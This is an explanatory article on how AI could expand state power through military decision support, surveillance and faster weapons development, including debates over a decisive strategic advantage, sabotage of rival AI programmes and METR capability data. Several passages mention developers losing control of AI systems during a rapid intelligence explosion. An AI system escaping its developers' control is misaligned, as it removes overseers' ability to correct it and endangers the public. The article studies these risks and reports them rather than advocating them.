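# How advanced AI could expand state power through military command, monitoring and weapons innovation

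## State power and the three ways AI could increase it

State power is a government's ability to coerce other states and the people it rules, by force or the threat of it. Governments have long increased this power by adopting new technology, and many now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to increase it further. Armies already use AI to search drone video and suggest targets, and police forces use it to recognise faces. Companies also sell general-purpose systems that can read, plan and write computer code, which governments can use as easily as businesses can. People disagree about how much AI changes who can coerce whom, partly because they often have different kinds of AI in mind.

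### What state power rests on

Hans Morgenthau, in a founding work of international relations, listed nine elements of national power, including geography, population, industrial capacity, morale and the quality of government. Daniels and Chang (2021) start from his list in *National Power After AI*, but warn that nobody has turned such lists into a reliable score, because power depends on the opponent and the kind of fight. In 1938, for example, Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that challenged the American one.

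A government's ability to use force depends mostly on four things: people who obey its orders, information about armies massing across the border and plots at home, weapons, and the money and industry to make and replace those weapons. Obedience is not guaranteed, because soldiers or police told to hold a trench or clear a square can refuse, desert or delay.

Technology changes how much each of these counts. Before the Industrial Revolution, Daniels and Chang write, a group's military power depended on how many people it could arm; afterwards it also depended on its factories. Railways made steel a strategic material, and the combustion engine did the same for oil. AI may do something similar for computing power, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that AI systems run on. Most of the spending on computing power is private. The US Defense Department expected to spend about $140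 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, while the largest American cloud companies were spending several hundred billion dollars on AI computing that year, according to a rough estimate in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A government that wants computing power has to buy it, commandeer it or build its own.

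### Directing forces, monitoring threats, speeding up innovation

AI could increase state power in three ways. One is through command and control, the military term for the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to direct forces and learn what those forces are doing. In the mid-nineteenth century, the electric telegraph let commanders do this in close to real time. In the usual account of Blitzkrieg, the German army combined radios with motor vehicles between the world wars and changed its way of fighting to suit them. The telegraph and radio carried orders faster, and AI could also do part of the work of producing them.

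The US military calls the process of striking a target the kill chain and usually divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To destroy a missile launcher mounted on a lorry, for example, staff must find it in satellite or drone imagery, fix its exact position, track it while it moves, choose a weapon and get the strike approved, fire, and then check whether the launcher was destroyed. Every step takes staff time, and the launcher may drive off before they finish. A decision-support system is software that gathers data, flags objects and proposes options during this process but leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting, which Palantir builds.

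Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The word "autonomous" causes confusion because a machine without a crew may still have a remote pilot. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) does not count a remotely piloted robot as autonomous. It classes a tripwire bomb as automatic, since the bomb reacts mechanically to one input. It defines an automated system as one that works through several pre-programmed steps, and an autonomous system as one that has some latitude in how it reaches a goal within set limits.

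AI could also let a government see more of what its opponents do. Horowitz's example is Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video. He notes that software performs the same basic task when it tags holiday photographs, and a government can use it to monitor its own streets as easily as a foreign airfield. Daniels and Chang suggest that this may favour authoritarian states, which already collect data on their populations with little regard for rights. General AI systems might also uncover things that no camera records. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could use other evidence to infer roughly what a cabinet said behind closed doors, without a spy or a leak. They present this as an extreme limit of what statistical prediction of human behaviour might do, and cite no case of it.

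The last way AI could increase state power is through innovation, by helping states develop new weapons, sensors and codebreaking methods sooner. Better sensors, for example, could weaken nuclear deterrence, in which a state refrains from attacking because enough of its opponent's nuclear weapons would survive to strike back. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely for this on submarines that nobody can find. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would then have made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went to sea, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners could have expected by the end of its service life. This scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. Researchers are working on magnetic detection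 and on superconductors that would improve it, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

### Three levels of AI

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can read, write, reason and produce code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer can turn such a model into an AI agent by connecting it to software tools and letting it carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

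People who argue about AI and state power may mean any of three levels of technology:

- Decision support of the kind that armies use now. Much of it is narrow, which is to say that it does one job, such as spotting vehicles in images, and a person acts on the output.
- Agents that do the work of a staff. A military staff is the body of officers who turn a commander's aim into orders: they assess the enemy, draft plans, schedule fuel and ammunition, and follow what happens. Agents at this level would do most of that and hand the commander a finished plan.
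- Systems better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, strategy and weapons design included. Many writers call this superintelligence. It is hypothetical.

Much apparent disagreement comes from shifting between these levels of AI. Horowitz restricted his analysis to narrow AI, and so took seriously the possibility that rivals would copy one another quickly. Pruet and colleagues deliberately set aside image recognition and the late stages of targeting and wrote about general systems that plan and reason. Both could be right. A targeting tool that mistakes lorries for launchers is not evidence against a claim about superintelligence, and a general can't use such a claim to work out what his army can field next year. The levels do overlap, though, because general models are taking over jobs that once needed specialised ones.

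### How capable general AI is at the end of 2026

The most widely cited measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks and times them, gives each task to an AI agent six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended.

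On this evidence, the best models can finish many well-specified technical jobs that would take a skilled person several hours, and they are improving quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3, the length of task it completes half the time, at around 110 minutes of human work. It found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a later estimate of four months. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At 80% success, the same model's horizon is about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities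 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks whose answers software can check but lagged on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

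These hours are not equivalent to hours of ordinary work, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people who had never seen the project before. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

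AI agents do worse on real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on the company's research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and part of the gap with METR's results arises because experts finish familiar work much faster than METR's newcomers do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Staff work in an army probably resembles these jobs more than METR's tidy tasks, and an enemy is also trying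 to mislead whoever does it.

Superhuman systems could arrive sooner if AI speeds up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's very uncertain guess that the use of AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

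### Three views, and the questions that divide them

One view is that the leading state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. Another is that the gains will be limited and widely shared, because the technology spreads through commerce and armies are slow to reorganise around it. A third is that AI could free rulers from depending on the soldiers, police and officials who can now refuse their orders. This view is compatible with either of the others. For example, a technology that every government acquires might leave the balance between states unchanged but still strengthen each government against its own people.

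The choice between the first two views depends largely on whether AI progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Pruet and colleagues reason that if capability rises gradually with computing power, a state that is behind has time to respond and little to gain from attacking. If capability jumps, that state may decide to cripple its rival's AI programme before the rival makes that jump. They also describe an intermediate case, in which AI becomes exceptionally good at a few things, such as cyber operations, but remains ordinary at the rest.

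The rest of the dispute comes down to matters of fact:

- Does AI let a small staff direct a large force? If so, a state could use far more of its weapons at once, and a ruler would need fewer officers to agree.
- Are faster decisions made with AI still sound, or do commanders approve errors they have no time to catch?
- Can autonomous weapons replace soldiers, including in holding ground and controlling crowds?
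- Can AI detect hidden forces and foreign attacks? A state that cannot find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers cannot safely ignore the threat of retaliation.
- Can a state monitor its whole population with AI, and does it have the means to act on what it learns?
- How much can AI speed up weapons development when prototypes still need testing and factories still need building?
- Does AI help states more in cyber attack or in defence?
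- Who can refuse or restrain a state that uses AI? The candidates include soldiers, courts, legislatures, foreign governments and the companies that supply the models.

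## The view that the leading state could gain a decisive advantage

Some people expect one state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that not even a nuclear power could resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a lead in 2014 as enough for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its opponents but can't stop a nuclear power from retaliating. AI might well give a state subnuclear dominance without ever giving it a strategic monopoly.

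Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case that the leading state could gain a decisive advantage in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that AI will automate AI research, the resulting systems will speed up research in general, new weapons will follow, and rivals won't be able to respond in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found the same steps in statements by several people in the industry. It points out that the argument also assumes that whoever builds the AI keeps control of it.

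### From automated research to new weapons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches the most competent humans at all intellectual work. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, one of the essays, Aschenbrenner argues that AI research will be among the easier jobs to automate, because researchers do it entirely on computers. He expected AI to match the best of them by the end of 2027. A company could then run many copies, and he estimates how many from the cost of running chips. Tens of millions of AI chips would produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips would do the thinking of very roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if the company kept half the chips for experiments.

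Aschenbrenner guesses that a million times more researchers would make progress only about ten times faster, because experiments also use computing power. At the current pace, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. Ten years of such progress in a single year would cut it about 100,000-fold, which he compares to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released in 2019 and 2023.

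The tenfold figure is the weakest number in the argument. The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard came from James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic AI researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. One possible answer is that researchers contribute little without much computing power. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers would waste less computing power, and colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could save three to ten times the computing power on most projects. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic on well-defined tasks, which is a real acceleration but well short of tenfold.

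The second step extends the speed-up from AI research to physical technology. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to make a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues for a similar rate. Fast AI research would not be enough, because a new sensor or engine has to work in the physical world. Aschenbrenner regards robotics as mainly a software problem, which AI would solve, and allows for a few years of delay to test and build the first robots.

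Nobody has built the weapons proposed for gaining such an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that subnuclear dominance could come from a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once, or from a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly would also require a way to stop nuclear retaliation, such as finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or building a missile defence that almost nothing gets through. Aschenbrenner's candidates in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, include mouse-sized drones that sneak up on nuclear forces and sabotage them, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

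Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that works for the US government, put a more cautious version of this view to a Senate subcommittee. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as one of the five problems to plan for. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. A state with such a model might find and exploit so many holes in an enemy's defences that the enemy could not launch a cyberattack in return. That would be an enormous advantage in cyberwar, but by itself it would leave the enemy's submarines at sea.

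### What a six-month lead is worth

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological gap can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

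If AI makes research ten times faster, a state that gets this speedup six months before its rival will, in that time, do research that would previously have taken five years. To get 20 to 30 years ahead, it would need a head start of two to three years, or ten to fifteen years if AI only doubles the pace of research.

The rival then speeds up too. If both states work at ten times the old pace, the gap stays at what used to be five years of research, which gives the leader about six months to use each invention before its rival has the same design. If the pace keeps rising, the gap in research grows, which is why believers in the dominance argument, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, think even a small lead could become insurmountable. The gap shrinks instead if each advance is harder to find than the last.

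The multiplication also applies only to work that AI speeds up. A factory that makes 100 interceptors a month will make 600 in six months, however advanced the design. If a weapon takes a year to test and build, the rival will have finished its own design before the leader deploys anything. The leader would still deploy first, but the rival would know roughly what to expect. The leader would also have to use new weapons against a nuclear power, whereas Iraq had no nuclear weapons and faced an army that had trained with its equipment for years.

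Aschenbrenner argues that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own to give a decisive advantage. AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, and superhuman hacking doesn't require factories. If he is right, production times matter much less. The case that a very short lead could be decisive therefore depends heavily on cyberattacks, and on whether they can reach nuclear forces.

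### Why the lead might not last

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the technology. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) refer to a five-level scale of computer security, on which a company at the top level could keep out a well-resourced state. They report that most assessments put AI companies at level two or three, and doubt any quick fix would get a company to four or five within months. Aschenbrenner, who agrees that theft is a danger, thinks China could easily have infiltrated the American labs of 2024 and that a person could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call. He also thinks China could make up for inferior chips by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States does.

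Developers that are behind can also catch up legally. They can pay for ordinary access to a better model and train their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Some companies also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that returns to computing power and data are diminishing, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it.

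Theft wouldn't close the gap completely. If research were running ten times faster and a rival stole a three-month-old model, that model would be two and a half years out of date at the old pace. The rival would also need chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that power would depend on the number of AI chips a state has as well as the quality of its models. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run a tenth as many copies. But the theft would still halve a six-month lead and let the rival start automating its own research immediately.

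How large a lead a state would need is an open question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that progress may be more continuous than people often assume when they talk as if the first state to cross a single threshold wins. A state whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it would have a much harder time dominating one just behind it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AGI would bring military advantages, but considers them uncertain and easy to overstate. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats the question as open for economic power too, and sets out a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

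An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could produce the large gap that the argument depends on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster this happens, the more likely the leader is to lose control of its own systems, in which case no state has the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control the default outcome of pursuing an intelligence explosion at full speed. Aschenbrenner takes the risk seriously and wants the leader to be able to pause for, say, six months to make its systems safe. Because such a pause would use up a six-month lead, he hopes for a lead of about two years, and says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

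### Sabotage and preventive attack

Rivals may not wait to find out whether the leader succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, and for that reason they expect other states to stop any attempt to build it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of Cold War nuclear deterrence. It involves a ladder of measures:

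- Spies read the messages of AI developers and find out what they are building.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- Missiles hit the data centre.
- The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could not protect itself. No defence can currently save an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, is one precedent for sabotaging a rival's programme. Another is from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.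 That case also counts against the argument, because the United States did not attack and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the standoff would be stable. Few cyberattacks have severely damaged their targets, even in wars between capable states, and a government-backed AI project would be much better protected than a company is today. If sabotage stopped working, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which might hit the wrong building because of bad intelligence. Algorithms and chips would also keep improving, until a state no longer needed one huge data centre that a rival could find and hit. They conclude that deterrence could delay AI progress but not stop it for good.

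Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes that the United States and its allies get so far ahead that China sees it can't win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepts limits on dangerous technology. The promise is the hard part, because China would have to trust a state that could soon overpower it, at a time when a Chinese attack might still work.

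### Why a false belief could still cause a war

Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of the payoffs in that dilemma. The table shows one state's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
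| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the objections | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because hurried development makes catastrophes such as runaway AI or nuclear war more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the decisive advantage may never arrive. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever it does. Their case depends on the claim that states can influence each other, through agreements with inspections and penalties or through deterrence.

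Much depends on what each government believes about the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed China racing to AGI. An American crash programme to beat China might therefore start a race between them.

This belief could also lead to war, even if it is wrong. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the war it would start by bombing the rival's data centres. If it expects the bombing to work, it has a reason to attack once it puts the chance of domination above one in ten, whatever the real chance is. The rival may know that its AI is nowhere near a wonder weapon, but its word alone would reassure nobody, because it would say the same thing either way. Mitre told the Senate that the capabilities states perceive could matter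 as much as the ones that exist.

There is a little evidence that this belief makes people more aggressive. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a tougher response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures, though they had nothing at stake. A formal model has a similar result. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a game where cooperation brings the most growth, and finds that they end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons or allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for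 both sides, such as misuse and loss of control. These results depend on the model's assumptions, which governments may not share.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try to make the belief in a decisive advantage less dangerous without settling whether it is true. They think an all-out race, driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would endanger the United States. Their strategy borrows from the Cold War, when each superpower made sure that enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to slow AI down or staking its security on reaching AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favors restraint, assurance and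 resilience over threats of preventive war.

Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that resilience can't save a military from weapons a century ahead of its own. If leads grow that large, he has a point, and resilience would only delay defeat. If leads are a few months and production is slow, though, resilience could work, because an attacker would gain little and the defender would have time to adapt. The strategy also conflicts with mutual sabotage, which requires each state to remain able to stop the other. For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Frelinger and Mueller's resilient AI industry would be harder to stop. A rival that believed in the decisive advantage could take that resilience as a sign that the United States was seeking it, and attack before the work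 was finished.

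## The view that the gains will be limited and widely shared

Many scholars of military innovation expect smaller gains from AI than Aschenbrenner does, and expect rivals to share in them. They argue that a new technology mostly helps the states that reorganise around it, which are often not the states that invented it. Reorganising an army takes years, which gives rivals time to copy the technology. Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed how every army fought but did not give any one state lasting control over the rest.

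### Why inventors often lose their lead

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but made limited use of it. Britain was the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own, and this transformed naval warfare. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* also gives the example of Prussia. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe acquired railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly.

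Horowitz explains these cases with his adoption capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how hard it is for armed forces to reorganise around it. The financial cost includes the price of each unit, which is usually lower if companies already make the technology for civilian customers. Reorganising is harder the more a force has to change its idea of its main job, and harder still if the change threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force. This difficulty can stop even a rich state from adopting an innovation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. If an innovation is cheap and requires little reorganisation, everyone copies it and the first state to adopt it gains little.

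By this theory, armies should find AI much easier to adopt when it changes little about how they already work. An army might quickly adopt software that tags objects in drone video, because it speeds up an existing job without threatening anyone's career. It might resist replacing crewed aircraft with large numbers of cheap drones, which would threaten many careers. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself.

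Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank for decades, similarly wrote that a revolution in warfare happens "only when new concepts of operation develop", and often only when armies create new organisations too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied his test to AI in an essay that predates the current models. The essay found that neither the United States nor China had changed its military organisation because of AI.

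### How quickly rivals could copy AI

Horowitz left open whether military AI would spread quickly. Companies built railways around the world to ship goods, so no army kept an advantage in railways for long. AI could spread the same way, since companies develop most of it and a trained model needs far less computing power to run than it took to train. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, spread slowly because they are expensive, complex and useful only for war. If the best military AI comes from secret defence research, or if only a few states can afford the computing power, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer.

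The evidence so far is mixed. Distillation, theft and published weights all help those who are behind, but the cost of building a frontier model has excluded most states. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND predicts that the gap between the great powers and emerging ones will grow, because no emerging power has the combination of chips, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. He also thinks the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into dominance, since both still depend on other countries for resources and markets. The two may therefore share the best AI while other states use weaker systems.

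A short lead can also have lasting effects. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes the advantage of moving first in cyber operations as "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The leader can repair its own software before anyone attacks it and hide ways of attacking inside an opponent's systems. Any that the opponent doesn't find will remain after it catches up in AI.

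The 2026 war in Iran gives some support to the view that military technology spreads. In *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (translated into Arabic), former Pentagon official Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the American lead. The United States controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but in 39 days Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iranian attacks killed seven American military personnel and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 radar plane, which left the United States with 15 E-3s. Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when Scharre wrote, and he judges that the United States did not achieve its aims.

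This is better evidence about cheap weapons than about AI. Missiles destroyed the E-3, and a country could have stockpiled missiles without any frontier model. The United States also had nothing like the superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes. But the war does show that a state can win nearly every engagement and still fail to achieve its aims.

### Why breadth of use may matter more than invention

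The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country leads in inventing it. These technologies have uses in almost every industry, but they raise a country's productivity only as firms across the economy learn to use them, which takes decades. On general-purpose technologies, Ding therefore disagrees with the many historians and strategists who assume that a country rises by dominating a new industry before anyone else.

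In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. A century later, Japan led in several electronics industries, but American firms made wider use of computers. He thinks education explains much of the difference, particularly whether a country trains large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding scientists. He also argues that common measures overrate China, because it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

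Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their main case. The military effects of electricity were broad but slow to arrive, and many of them came through civilian industry. If AI follows this pattern, a state's number of competent AI engineers will be a better predictor of its future military power than the quality of its best laboratory.

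AI could spread much faster than electricity did. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy them, rewire the building and retrain the workers. An office can start using a new model on the day it comes out, and AI agents could do some of the work of adapting software and teaching the staff. A delay may also leave a state further behind. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, as the later estimate based on METR's data suggests, a state that is a year behind uses models that handle tasks only an eighth as long. Machine tools did not improve eightfold between 1879 and 1880. Even so, an army can't use a model well if its records are on paper or its secret networks can't run the software.

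### Why cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021/22), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why AI might increase an army's need for capable people. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing. A decision also requires data, action and judgement, which means deciding how much the possible outcomes matter. When something becomes easier to get, people want more of whatever they use with it, so easier prediction should make good data and good judgement more valuable.

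Suppose that software detects a vehicle and estimates the probability *p* that it is a missile launcher rather than a lorry. Let *L* be the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of hitting a lorry by mistake. Firing makes sense if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. At a probability of 90%, the commander should fire unless the mistake would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good. The software supplies *p*, but somebody has to decide how *C* compares with *L*. The estimate also depends on the data. If the enemy has disguised lorries as launchers and the true probability is 50%, firing makes sense only if the mistake would be less bad than success would be good.

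Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and by how clear the judgement is:

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate the task, as in routine logistics | Combine people and machines, as in intelligence analysis |
| Poor data | Danger of automating too early | Leave the task to people, as in strategy |

An enemy can move a task from the top row to the bottom one by jamming sensors or planting false information. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect data and judgement to become targets themselves. The gains from AI would be large in warehouses and much smaller in the parts of war where an opponent tries to deceive.

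### What changes if AI can supply the judgement

The argument is weaker for general models than for the narrow systems that most armies used when Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote. "Judgement" covers both deciding what matters and making sense of a confusing situation, and a general model could help with both. It could read a commander's orders, the rules of engagement and records of past decisions, and estimate how that commander would weigh destroying a launcher against killing a busload of civilians. The commander would still choose the aims of the operation, but might not need hundreds of experienced officers to apply them to each case.

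Current models are probably not good enough to automate tactical decisions. In a RAND review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write that existing AI is well suited to finding and classifying targets. Tactical decisions may require what they call robust world models, which represent physics, cause and effect, and ethical and social risks. They think automating these decisions would probably take a "step change" in quality, though they allow that some decisions to fire are clear enough for AI already. They were describing the models of late 2025, but METR still found judgement to be a weak point in later tests.

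If AI does develop excellent military judgement, having good officers will be less of an advantage. The state with the best model would also have the best judgement, which supports the view that the leading state could dominate. But if rivals can buy or copy a similar model, armies with weak officers would gain the most and the gap would narrow. In either case, the model would still lack information that no sensor had collected.

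### RAND's study of four competitions

The RAND paper *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026 by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues, examines what would happen to war if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. It covers how AI might change four contests within warfare, rather than who would win a particular war. The contests are large numbers of weapons against high quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

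The study's overall advice is that the US military should use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains why, according to the study, AI is unlikely to replace mission command with a single brilliant general. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and making either one smarter would not solve that problem.

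According to the study's key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, the United States should also plan for sophisticated enemies that adapt, and should not expect AI to give it an unassailable first-mover advantage. The side that best manages the change to an AI-enabled force may have an advantage over the side with the best algorithm.

That is sensible advice for a military that doesn't know how large its lead will be. It is weaker as evidence against a decisive advantage, because an enemy five years behind might not be able to adapt in time. The contests also affect each other. A state that broke into its rival's command network, for example, might learn where the rival had hidden its forces. Burdette and his colleagues call their assessment preliminary.

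### How adoption is going in the United States

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law requires them. It also requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but leaves the guidance on how to do this for later. The 30-day deadline makes sense if models improve as quickly as METR's data suggest, because a year-long approval process would give soldiers models that were already far behind.

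Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think the Pentagon needed to remove these barriers but has done too little to make sure the AI it adopts is reliable. In their view, how broadly an army integrates a capability matters more in military competition than whether it fields the most advanced system first. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies that can supply frontier AI to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the people and facilities that evaluate models. A presidential memorandum in June made reliability one of its four priorities, but gave no office responsibility for it and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry warn that soldiers will bypass systems they don't trust, which would confine adoption to a few enthusiastic offices.

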